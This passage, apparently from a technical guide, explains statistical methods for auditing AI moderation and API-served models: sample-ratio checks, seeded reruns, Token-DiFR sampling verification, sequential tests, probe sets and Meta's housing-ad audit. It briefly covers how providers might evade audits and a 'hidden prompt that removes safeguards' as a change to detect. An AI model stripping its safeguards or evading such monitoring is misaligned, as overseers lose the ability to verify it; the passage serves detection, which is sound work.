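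Overrides are simple to check if they have their own field. The auditor counts the posts whose final state differs from the model's decision and makes sure that the 1,160 removals don't include any that a moderator added later.

Retries can change the shares even when the sampler works correctly each time. Suppose the model picks three options at 20/30/50, but the software can't read one in ten of its answers for the second option, and the system retries until it gets a usable answer. The final shares are then 20.6/27.8/51.5. Abaskohi and colleagues also repeat a request when they can't extract an answer, so a similar effect could slightly distort their results for models that often break the required format. The log should keep unusable attempts as well as usable ones.

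#### Lost and mislabelled records in experiments

In an online experiment, a sample ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned and actual group sizes that is too large to be chance. Nie and colleagues give the example of a planned even split that put 2,108 users in one group and 3,183 in the other, nearly 15 standard errors from equal. The test for this mismatch is the same as the one for group C, with every user's probability set to 0.5.

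*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) cites two causes of mismatch from earlier work. Zhao and colleagues (2016) reported a faulty hashing algorithm that biased the assignment. Fabijan and colleagues (2019) described an experiment that assigned users correctly, but data cleaning later removed people from one group with a probability that depended on their behavior. The second fault is harder to find by reading the assignment code, because that code is correct. In content moderation, a clean-up job that deletes the log lines of posts that users withdrew could have the same effect.

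Nie and colleagues describe three cases at eBay from 2021, all caused outside the randomisation code:

- One experiment used only 20 of the 100 buckets, but about 0.3 per cent of its users belonged to the other 80. A tracking application had logged different user identifiers from the ones that the assignment code received.
- A new version of the site made pages slower in one country. eBay's filter identified bots by how quickly they acted, so slower pages let more bots through, and the mismatch there reached about 11 per cent. Counts in other experiments in that country rose too.
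- An experiment redirected the users in its test group to a new service. The extra step sometimes failed or caused delays, so fewer of them appeared in the data.

Attaching the wrong identifier to a post would be especially serious in a subgroup audit, because the log could also attach the wrong group. Group C's excess removals might then be removals of another group's posts.

eBay narrows down the cause by checking when the mismatch began and whether it was present at assignment or appeared only once users reached the feature. It also looks for other experiments that changed on the same day, and for sites, devices or browsers where the mismatch is concentrated. If group C's excess began on the day of a software release and occurred on only one server, there would be very few possible causes.

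### Rerunning the same posts

Reruns let the auditor change one thing at a time. The expected figures in this table are for 2,000 posts that all have probabilities of 20/30/50:

| Seed | Version | Expected result | What the differences show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | About 8 decisions change if each boundary moves by 0.002 | Numerical noise, or a fault in the sampler or log |
| New | Same | About 760 decisions stay the same | Intended randomness |
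| Same | New | About 240 decisions change if the new version's shares are 16/26/58 | A change in the model |

The first row should give a match for nearly every post. If hundreds of decisions change, the system is using something the log doesn't record, or the logged version isn't the one that ran.

With new seeds, the expected agreement is the 38 per cent calculated earlier. If 1,900 of the 2,000 decisions stay the same, the system isn't really drawing at random and may be ignoring the seed or returning stored answers. If the probabilities differ between posts, the auditor calculates the expected agreement by adding up the squares of each post's three probabilities and averaging these sums across posts.

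The third row shows the effect of an update from 20/30/50 to 16/26/58, which lowers the two boundaries from 0.20 to 0.16 and from 0.50 to 0.42. About 80 posts change from left up to labelled and about 160 from labelled to removed, so every change is towards a harsher outcome.

Reusing the old seeds makes the comparison much more precise. The new version removes about 160 more posts, with a standard error of about 12. With new seeds, the standard error would be about 31, because many decisions would change at random in both directions.

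### Variation within and between posts

Reruns can also measure how far a system decides at random and how far it has fixed answers. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as removal, splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Here p is the probability of removal for one post and p̄ is its average over all posts. The first term on the right is the variation within posts, which comes from random draws. The second is the variation between posts, which comes from differences in how the model treats them.

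| Posts | Within posts | Between posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half have p = 0.2, half have p = 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Half have p = 0, half have p = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The auditor can calculate both parts from logged probabilities. If no probabilities were logged, two runs with different seeds are enough, because the within-post variance is half the rate at which the runs disagree about removal. In the second row, the runs would disagree on 32 per cent of posts, so the within-post variance is 0.16.

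Pairs of moderators who judge the same posts provide the same figures for humans. Suppose moderators disagree about removal on 32 per cent of posts, but two runs of the model disagree on only 10 per cent. If both remove half of the posts overall, the model's totals match, but its within-post variance is only 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the moderators. The model's decisions on individual posts vary too little, which a comparison of monthly shares would not reveal.

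Reruns with the same seed separate intended randomness from unintended noise in the within-post variance. If these reruns disagree about removal on 0.2 per cent of posts, noise contributes 0.001 to the variance. In the second row, that leaves 0.159 for intended randomness, so noise is negligible. If same-seed runs disagreed almost as often as runs with new seeds, most of the randomness would come from somewhere other than the sampler.

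### Checking written answers with Token-DiFR

A model that writes out its reasoning makes hundreds of random choices before it reaches a decision. Replaying the final draw doesn't show whether the earlier choices followed the agreed procedure. Karvonen and colleagues designed a method called Token-DiFR to check all of them. It works as follows:

1. The company running the model and the auditor agree on the model, its settings and a seed.
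2. The company's software chooses each token by Gumbel-max sampling, the method already described for SGLang. It uses the seed to generate the random numbers, multiplies them by the temperature and adds them to the candidates' scores, and the highest total wins.
3. The auditor feeds the finished text into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the scores at every position, so this is quicker than writing the text again.
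4. The auditor adds the same random numbers and finds which token should have won at each position.
5. The score for a position is the winning total minus the total of the token that the company reported. It is zero if they are the same token. The auditor caps very large scores so that a few extreme values don't dominate.
6. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted runs.

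For example, suppose the temperature is 1 and the options score 0 for leaving a post up, 0.405 for labelling it and 0.916 for removing it. If the random numbers added to these are 1.20, 0.95 and 0.40, the totals are 1.200, 1.355 and 1.316, so the post should be labelled. If the company reported removal instead, its mismatch score would be 0.039, the difference between the totals for labelling and removal. Rounding could explain a mismatch that small, but a mismatch score of 3 would be much harder to excuse.

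The moderation platform's sampler uses segments of a line instead of Gumbel noise, and Karvonen and colleagues describe a version for that too. This version assumes the draw has a small random error and calculates the chance that the draw fell in the reported option's segment. In the earlier example, the draw was 0.4987 and the removal boundary was 0.5. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.002, the chance that the draw fell in the removal segment is about 26 per cent. With a draw of 0.45, the chance would be practically zero.

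Calibration on trusted runs sets the threshold, because honest systems also differ. Karvonen and colleagues ran three models on 2,000 prompts each and counted how often the tokens matched a reference run on an H200 processor:

| What differed from the reference | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| An older processor (A100) | 99% | 99% | 97% |
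| Different software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Model weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The match rate of over 98 per cent given earlier doesn't hold for the largest model on different hardware or software. Even the wrong seed gives a high match rate, because most words in a sentence are so close to certain that any seed would pick them. A forced choice is much more informative. If three options have probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, a wrong seed would match only 38 per cent of the time, and its chance of matching ten times in a row is about one in 16,000.

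Large faults are still easy to detect across different processors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit compression from trusted runs almost perfectly with 300 tokens. (Companies compress models to save money, but this sometimes lowers quality.) But when the trusted runs included both kinds of processor, Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. When the hardware and software matched, a few thousand tokens were enough.

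Deciding which runs to trust is partly a judgment call. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the different software caused deviations about as large as one of the deliberate faults, so Karvonen and colleagues left runs using that software out of the trusted set in their main results. Including them would have made real faults harder to detect. An auditor should choose the trusted runs, like the tolerance, before seeing the results.

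How the auditor combines the scores also matters for rare faults. In one test, the sampler ignored the model 1 per cent of the time and picked one of the two leading tokens at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores did not detect this, but counting only the most extreme scores, roughly the top 0.01 per cent, detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

At temperature 0 the method needs no seed, so outsiders can use it on any open model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. One company's outputs were close to those of the full-precision model, and another's matched the compressed version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor should therefore compare the exact text the model received before blaming its weights for a mismatch.

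### Three faults at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers between August and early September 2025. It shows how hard diagnosis becomes when several parts of a system fail at once. The account is the company's own, but it is unusually detailed.

The first fault, in routing, began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to the way servers shared traffic raised this to a peak of 16 per cent on 31 August. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had many bad answers and others had none. In a subgroup audit, this could look like unequal treatment if one group's users happened to reach the wrong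 servers more often.

The second fault was a setting, introduced on 25 August, that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. As a result, a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the model's replies.

The third bug was in token selection. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug occasionally made this method drop the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

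On the moderation platform, dropping the most probable option would turn 20/30/50 into 40/60/0. If this happened to 10 per cent of posts, the overall shares would be 22/33/45. The audit's result would then depend on where the software logs its probabilities. If it logs them before the faulty step, their average matches the target and the auditor correctly blames the sampler. If it logs them afterwards, their average is 22/33/45, which matches the decisions, and the auditor wrongly blames the model. Logging the probabilities at both points prevents this mistake.

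Anthropic found the causes slowly. Its usual tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults produced different symptoms on different systems, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

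## Watching for drift while the system runs

A monthly audit can leave a fault unnoticed for weeks. If a software release on 2 October makes the moderation model too harsh, nobody compares its decisions with the target until November. The platform could check every day instead, but the tests described so far are valid for only one look at the data.

### Why daily chi-square tests raise false alarms

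If the platform runs a chi-square test at the 5 per cent level on each day's posts, a system that matches its target still has a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

Testing the running total each day is less wasteful, and false alarms build up more slowly because each test shares most of its data with the last. For a single share, such as removals, the chance of a false alarm is about 8 per cent after two equally spaced tests, 14 per cent after five, 25 per cent after 20 and 32 per cent after 50. It keeps rising after that, and as Lindon and Malek point out, anyone who repeats a fixed-sample test until it rejects will eventually get a rejection.

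They also simulated a matching system and stopped each run as soon as the chi-square p-value fell below 0.05. They report 654 false rejections in 10,000 runs, against 37 for their own sequential test. A rate of 6.5 per cent is implausibly low for repeated testing, since testing just twice, at well-spaced points, already gives a higher rate. The actual number of runs was probably 1,000, which would make the rates 65 and 3.7 per cent.

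### A test that allows any number of looks

The sequential test of Lindon and Malek compares two predictions of each decision. One is the target. The other comes from a mixture of all possible shares, weighted by a Dirichlet distribution, which has one number α for each option. These numbers work like imaginary earlier decisions. If the log already holds s decisions for an option, the mixture's prediction for that option is:

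(α + s) / (sum of all the αs + number of decisions so far)

The odds against the target start at 1. Each decision multiplies them by the mixture's predicted probability for the chosen option, divided by that option's target share. Suppose every α is 1 and the target is 20/30/50, with 20% for leaving a post up and 50% for removing it. The mixture first predicts 1/3 for each option, so a removal multiplies the odds by (1/3) / 0.5, lowering them to 0.67. The mixture now predicts 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the model leaves the next post up, that multiplies the odds by 0.25 / 0.2, raising them to 0.83.

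After any number of decisions, the product of these steps is:

odds = B(α₁ + s₁, α₂ + s₂, α₃ + s₃) / B(α₁, α₂, α₃) × 1 / (p₁^s₁ × p₂^s₂ × p₃^s₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the target shares, and B is the multivariate beta function, available in standard statistical software. The auditor declares a mismatch as soon as the odds reach 1/u, where u is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For u = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

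The rule works because the odds behave like money in a fair game when the model matches its target. If the mixture predicts m₁, m₂ and m₃, the average multiplier for the next decision is p₁ × (m₁/p₁) + p₂ × (m₂/p₂) + p₃ × (m₃/p₃), which is m₁ + m₂ + m₃, or 1. So a player who starts with £1 has £1 on average, however long the game lasts. If more than one player in 20 reached £20 and stopped there, the average would exceed £1. At most 5 per cent of matching systems therefore ever reach odds of 20, even if the auditor checks after every decision. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

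In one simulation, Lindon and Malek drew decisions with true shares of 10%, 30% and 60% and tested them against a target of 10%, 40% and 50%. The test rejected the target after 144 decisions, which was quick. With every α set to 1, the odds in this case take about 300 decisions on average to reach 20.

#### How fast the evidence grows

In the long run, the logarithm of the odds grows by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) of the true shares from the target for each decision. For shift 2, where the shares are 14/30/56 instead of 20/30/50, this is:

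0.14 × ln(0.14/0.20) + 0.56 × ln(0.56/0.50) ≈ 0.0135 nats

The odds reach 20 when their logarithm reaches 3.0, so the test needs at least 3.0 / 0.0135, or about 220 decisions. In practice it needs more, because the mixture's early predictions use shares that turn out to be wrong. With every α at 1, the average is about 570 decisions. An 80 per cent chance of detection takes up to about 900, compared with 382 for a single chi-square test, because this test allows the results to be checked at any time.

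A better choice of mixture shortens the detection delay. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the mixture around the target when departures are likely to be small. With αs of 20, 30 and 50, equivalent to 100 imaginary decisions, the average delay for shift 2 falls to about 350 decisions.

Large faults show up much sooner. At a streaming company, a version of the test that compares event rates took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60 per cent of devices.

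#### Intervals that stay valid

Like the chi-square test, this test flags even a mismatch that the platform tolerates. It would raise an alarm about group B after about 5,400 posts, or a little over a month.

Confidence sequences avoid this. At each look, the auditor collects every set of shares that the test wouldn't reject as the target. With u = 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that this collection contains the true shares at every look. The auditor can therefore watch the resulting interval for the share of removals and wait to act until the whole interval lies outside the tolerance.

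These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After group C's 2,000 posts, the sequence gives an interval of about 3 to 13 points for the gap in removals, compared with 5.8 to 10.2 for the ordinary 95 per cent interval. Group C would need about 6,000 posts, or three months, to fail by this method. The platform would do better to use the exact test as an early warning, then audit the group on posts that arrive after the alarm, because reusing the posts that triggered it would bias the audit towards failure.

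A confidence sequence can also reveal drift without any target. In a signup experiment that Lindon and Malek describe, the intervals from different times eventually had no value in common. That would rarely happen if the signup rates were constant, so they concluded that the rates had changed.

### A different target for each case

When the target is fixed, a change in the case mix looks like drift. In the second month of the satire and spam example, a sequential test against 20/30/50 would raise an alarm after about 130 posts on average, even though the model matched the moderators' decisions exactly.

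Lindon and Malek use one target throughout, but their proof also works if each post has its own. The average multiplier is still 1, provided that the alternative prediction for a post is fixed before the model decides it. That prediction can't be one set of shares for all posts, because satire and spam need different ones. The auditor can instead tilt each post's own target by multiplying its removal share by 1.5, say, and rescaling the shares to add up to 1:

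| | Target | Tilted prediction | Multiplier if removed | Multiplier otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | 30 / 50 / 20 | 27.3 / 45.5 / 27.3 | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| Spam | 10 / 10 / 80 | 7.1 / 7.1 / 85.7 | 1.07 | 0.71 |

For satire, the average multiplier under the target is 0.2 × 1.36 + 0.8 × 0.91, or 1. The odds rise only if the model removes more than the target share of each type, regardless of the mix of types. The auditor can run several tilts at once, in both directions for each option, and average their odds. The threshold of 20 still applies because the average of fair games is also a fair game.

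If logged probabilities replace the human targets, the same calculation becomes a running check on the sampler.

The guarantee depends on accurate targets. If the human share for satire is set 2 percentage points too low, false evidence of drift builds up as posts come in and eventually triggers an alarm, even if the model is perfect. Repeated copies of a text also break the guarantee if the model always gives them the same answer, because the decisions after the first are no longer uncertain.

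### Catching a change that comes late

A sequential test that has run since launch is slow to detect a recent change. Suppose group C matches its target for six months, or 12,000 posts, and then undergoes shift 2. By then the odds have fallen to about 1 in 2,000, because the target has predicted the decisions better than the mixture. The new decisions also change the overall shares very little. The test would need about 3,700 more posts, or nearly two months, to raise an alarm, while a new test would need about 570 posts, or nine days.

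The platform can limit the influence of old data in three ways. It can restart the test every month. It can run a chi-square test each day on a sliding window, such as the latest 600 posts, with a much higher threshold than usual. Or it can use a cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

A CUSUM for shift 2 adds a score to a running total for each decision. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the option's share under shift 2 to its target share, which is −0.357 for leaving a post up, 0 for a label and +0.113 for a removal. The detector resets the total to zero whenever it drops below zero, so months of matching decisions can't delay an alarm. The total tends to fall while the model matches the target, and rises by an average of 0.0135 per post after the shift.

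This CUSUM would miss shift 1, which moves posts from labels to removals, because the average score would be −0.008 and the total would keep returning to zero. Detecting shifts in every direction requires six CUSUMs, one for each way of moving posts from one option to another.

The figures below are estimates for group C, based on standard approximations. The last three methods are set to allow roughly one false alarm per 40,000 posts, or 20 months of the group's traffic.

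| Method | Posts needed to detect shift 2 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sequential test since launch | 3,700 | At most a 5% chance, ever |
| New sequential test every 2,000 posts | 570 to 1,800, depending on when the change comes | At most 1 per 40,000 posts |
| Daily chi-square test on the latest 600 posts, threshold 11.4 | 500 | About 1 per 40,000 posts |
| Six CUSUMs, threshold 8 | 530 | About 1 per 40,000 posts |

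Restarts have the strongest guarantee but can be slow to detect a change that comes mid-month. The window and the CUSUMs are faster, but they work best for shifts of about the size the auditor expected. For example, a lasting 3-point shift would put the 600-post window over its threshold on only about one day in ten, so an alarm could easily take more than a month. An auditor could sensibly combine a set of CUSUMs for sudden faults with a long-running sequential test for small, lasting ones.

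### Watching many groups at once

If the platform restarts a test for each of its five groups every month, with u = 0.05, it can expect up to three false alarms a year. Setting u to 0.01 for each group lowers that limit to 0.6. The odds must then reach 100 instead of 20, but they grow exponentially, so detecting shift 2 takes only about 120 more decisions. With 30 cells and a threshold of 600, it takes about 250 more than with a threshold of 20.

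Nie and colleagues warn that at eBay's much larger scale, with thousands of experiments running at the same time, even a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent can slow down work through needless investigations. eBay's first monitor for unequal group sizes, a t-test, was far too sensitive. A two-to-three split is alarming when the groups have 2,000 and 3,000 users but means nothing when they have two and three. eBay replaced the t-test with a series of sequential tests, which it says greatly reduced false alarms.

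Group E gets only 200 posts a month, so collecting the 570 decisions needed to detect shift 2 would take almost three months. But a new model or a software fault often affects every group, and a test that pools posts from all groups, about 20,000 a month, could detect a general shift in less than a day. The platform should run this test alongside the group tests. A fault confined to group E needs a different approach.

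### Probe cases

The platform can keep a fixed set of posts and run them through the system every week. Because the posts never change, any change in the results comes from the system. If the set has 100 posts from each group, group E has as many as group A, and the auditor can compare group E's logged probabilities before and after an update without waiting for new posts.

If the platform reuses each probe's seed, the decisions also help detect drift. Shift 2 moves both boundaries between options by 0.06, so about 60 of the 500 probes would get a different decision. Numerical noise that moved each boundary by 0.002 would change about two decisions.

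Probes also help explain an alarm from the live system. If the live shares have moved but the probes' results haven't, the likely cause is a change in the case mix, which the auditor can confirm with case-mix standardisation. If both have moved in the same direction, the system itself has probably drifted.

A probe set can miss several kinds of drift:

- A model may handle old posts as before and misjudge new slang, so a set from January says little about an election in October.
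- Faults that depend on traffic may not affect the probes. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests, so a run of 500 probes would have included about four, and perhaps none if it took a different route from users' requests.
- If moderators change how they judge the same posts, the target moves and the probes' results don't.

The platform can replace a tenth of the probes each month with recent posts and ask moderators to judge some of the old ones again. It should run the old and new sets together at least once, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of changing posts for drift. It should keep the probes out of training data, because a model trained on them could do well on them but not on other posts.

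### Silent changes by an API provider

A company that uses a model through an API may not know when the provider changes it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for such changes by comparing text sampled from the API now with text from a trusted copy of the model or from the same API at an earlier date. Comparing against the API's earlier output also works for closed models.

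The test runs the same prompts through both sources several times and measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. If answers from the same source are more similar to each other than to answers from the other source, the distributions probably differ. The difference in average similarity is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one-letter answers, it reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the shares, which is 0.06² + 0.06², or 0.0072, for shift 2. A permutation test can then show whether chance explains the result.

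Gao and colleagues tested the method on open models that they had compressed or watermarked. Using 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer, the method had a median power of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which hardly changes the output.

In summer 2024, they used it on 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave different answers from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

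A test can fail even if the provider hasn't swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that running the same model on different software can also produce large distances.

#### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the API each question only once. Providers could recognise repeated or unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model, so the test uses ordinary user questions. It works as follows:

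1. The auditor sends 100 questions to the API and gets one answer to each.
2. A trusted local copy of the model answers each question 100 times.
3. For every answer, the local model scores how far down its own list of likely tokens each chosen token was. The score is the average logarithm of these positions.
4. The auditor finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100 local ones, breaking ties at random.
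5. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly, with about 10 of the 100 in each tenth of the range. A Cramér-von Mises test, which measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread, gives the p-value.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with the MMD test, using 100 API calls for each. They varied the share of answers that came from an altered model from none to all and averaged the power over that range:

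| Change to the model | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden prompt that removes safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests are nearly useless at detecting 8-bit compression. The rank test did better in one case involving a real service. The provider's interface dropped the space at the start of every answer, which shifted every character by one place, and the MMD test flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21 per cent.

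The rank test needs a local copy of the model, so it can't check closed models. Both methods compare whole distributions, whereas Token-DiFR uses a shared seed to check individual tokens.

#### Cheaper checks that can run every hour

Full comparisons are too expensive to repeat constantly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of each reply. They compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. Because some endpoints are much noisier than others, they raised an alarm only when the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

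More than four months of monitoring turned up 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. No provider confirmed any of the changes it was asked about, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. But the checks need log probabilities, which were returned by only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

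Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using prompts on which its two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, tiny numerical differences make the answer vary between the two, and a small change to the model usually breaks the tie. Each day they took three answers to each of up to five such prompts and measured the total variation distance (TV) between these and 50 earlier answers.

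With only three answers, the noise floor is a TV of 0.25 for an exact 50-50 tie. The rule therefore averaged the distances over the prompts and required the average to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. In 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

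Neither of these methods works as designed for GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log probabilities and has no temperature setting. A company that uses it could still apply Model Equality Testing to a stored sample of the model's earlier answers.

None of these tests shows which subgroup a change affects. A new model could answer "x" differently and still treat every group as before, or a small change in the instructions could affect only posts in one language. After an alarm, the company should rerun its probe cases and compare the results for each group.

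## A court-supervised audit: Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and filed a settlement with the complaint. A federal court in New York entered the settlement on 27 June. The department alleged that Meta had broken the Fair Housing Act by letting advertisers target housing advertisements by sex and race, and by the way it placed them. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings the mix of people who see a housing advertisement closer to the mix who could have seen it. It also agreed to report the results every four months until 27 June 2026.

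An independent reviewer checks each report. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the department consented. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. Its earlier reports, from June 2023, October 2023, March 2024 and June 2024, have the same title.

### What the settlement compares

The Meta audit measures how each advertisement's impressions, or individual displays, split among the groups. This differs from the moderation audit, which measures how each group's decisions split among the options.

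The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in the eligible audience who saw this particular advertisement. The target is the makeup of the eligible audience, with each person weighted by the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days. If an eligible audience has equal numbers of women and men, but each woman saw 300 advertisements and each man 200, women should receive 60 per cent of this advertisement's impressions.

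On the moderation platform, the equivalent check would compare each group's share of removed posts with its share of all posts. Group A writes 60 per cent of the posts, so it should account for 60 per cent of the removals. A model that removed every post would pass. Similarly, the mix of people shown a housing advertisement can match the eligible audience perfectly whether the advertisement gets 1,000 impressions or 100,000.

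The settlement calls the distance between the two audiences "variance", although it isn't the statistical variance used earlier. The formula is:

variance = ½ × (|e₁ − a₁| + |e₂ − a₂| + … )

Here e₁ is the first group's share of eligible impressions and a₁ is its share of actual impressions. Meta calculates one figure for sex, with two groups, and one for estimated race, with four. An invented advertisement might have these shares:

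| | White | Hispanic | African American | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 60% | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Actual | 54% | 20% | 16% | 10% |

The result is (6 + 3 + 3 + 0) / 2 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06. Guidehouse calls this measure "earth mover's distance", but the formula is for total variation distance (TV). As shown earlier, the two are equal when all groups are treated as equally far apart. Treating them this way makes sense here because racial groups have no order.

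The comparison starts from the audience the advertiser targeted. If an advertiser could exclude a group, that group would be missing from the eligible audience and the distance could still be zero. Other terms of the settlement therefore limit the targeting options for housing ads and end a tool that built audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers.

### How the system changes delivery

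Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the mechanism from Meta's publications. Whenever a user could see an advertisement, Meta holds an auction among the advertisements that target that user. The highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta normally sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget.

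VRS multiplies the bid by another number. Suppose an advertisement has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it would lose to an advertisement with a total value of 0.30. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total rises to 0.35 and the advertisement wins.

While an advertisement runs, VRS repeatedly measures how much the audience that has seen it differs from the eligible audience. A machine-learning module uses the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the potential viewer to raise or lower the bid. The module doesn't receive the viewer's race or sex. Advertisers don't learn how VRS has changed their bids.

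### Targets and results

Coverage is the percentage of advertisements whose distance is at or below a threshold, either 0.05 or 0.10. It excludes advertisements with fewer than 300 impressions. The department and Meta agreed on coverage targets in January 2023, and the court adopted them as an order. The targets rose twice during 2023 and then stayed fixed for the rest of the term.

Guidehouse verified these results for May to August 2024:

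| | Target, 300 or more impressions | Achieved | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 0.10 | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 0.05 | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 0.10 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 0.05 | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Still, for 16.2 per cent of the advertisements with at least 300 impressions, the racial mix of the actual audience differed from that of the eligible audience by more than 10 percentage points. The targets would have allowed this for up to 19.9 per cent of them, and nothing limits how large the difference can be for those advertisements.

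Meta also met the targets in the four earlier periods, sometimes narrowly. These are the figures for race within 0.10, for advertisements with at least 300 impressions:

| Period | Target | Achieved | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 5.9 |
| May–August 2023 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 6.1 |
| September–December 2023 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 1.2 |
| January–April 2024 | 80.1% | 81.4% | 1.3 |
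| May–August 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 3.7 |

The periods aren't perfectly comparable. In 2023 the calculation included only advertisements that began and ended within the period. From 2024 it also included advertisements that began earlier but ended within the period.

Coverage ignores the direction of each error, so small errors that all go the same way can pass. Suppose African American users make up 13 per cent of every eligible audience but receive 9 per cent of every advertisement's impressions, with the missing 4 points going to White users. Every advertisement has a distance of 0.04 and coverage is 100 per cent. Over 10,000 advertisements with 1,000 impressions each, African American users would receive 900,000 impressions instead of 1.3 million. An auditor could detect this shortfall by adding up each group's expected and actual impressions over all advertisements, using the counts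 that Meta already gives Guidehouse.

### What 300 impressions can show

If each of 300 impressions were an independent draw from the eligible shares, the noise-floor formula gives an expected TV of about 0.023 for two equal groups and about 0.035 for the invented 60/17/13/10 mix. Neutral delivery would therefore exceed the 0.05 threshold about 7 per cent of the time for sex and 15 per cent for race. With 1,000 impressions, the expected distances fall to 0.013 and 0.019.

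Real impressions aren't independent, because the same person can see an advertisement several times. If 100 people each saw it three times, the 300 impressions would be only as informative as 100 independent ones, and the expected distances would rise to 0.040 and 0.060. VRS corrects delivery as the advertisement runs, which may instead bring the final shares closer to the target than independent draws would.

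Independent sampling can't explain all the misses. From May to August 2024, 36 per cent of advertisements exceeded 0.05 for race, more than twice the 15 per cent expected if each had only 300 independent impressions. Repeat views and the noise that Meta adds for privacy may explain some of the rest.

The settlement passes or fails each advertisement on its measured distance, without a confidence interval. That is reasonable for judging who saw the advertisement, because a family that wasn't shown it missed the flat whether the cause was chance or the algorithm. But a single advertisement with few impressions is weak evidence of how the system tends to behave. With 300 independent impressions, a perfectly balanced system would pass the earlier rule for certifying a share for sex only about 5 per cent of the time.

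### What Guidehouse could check

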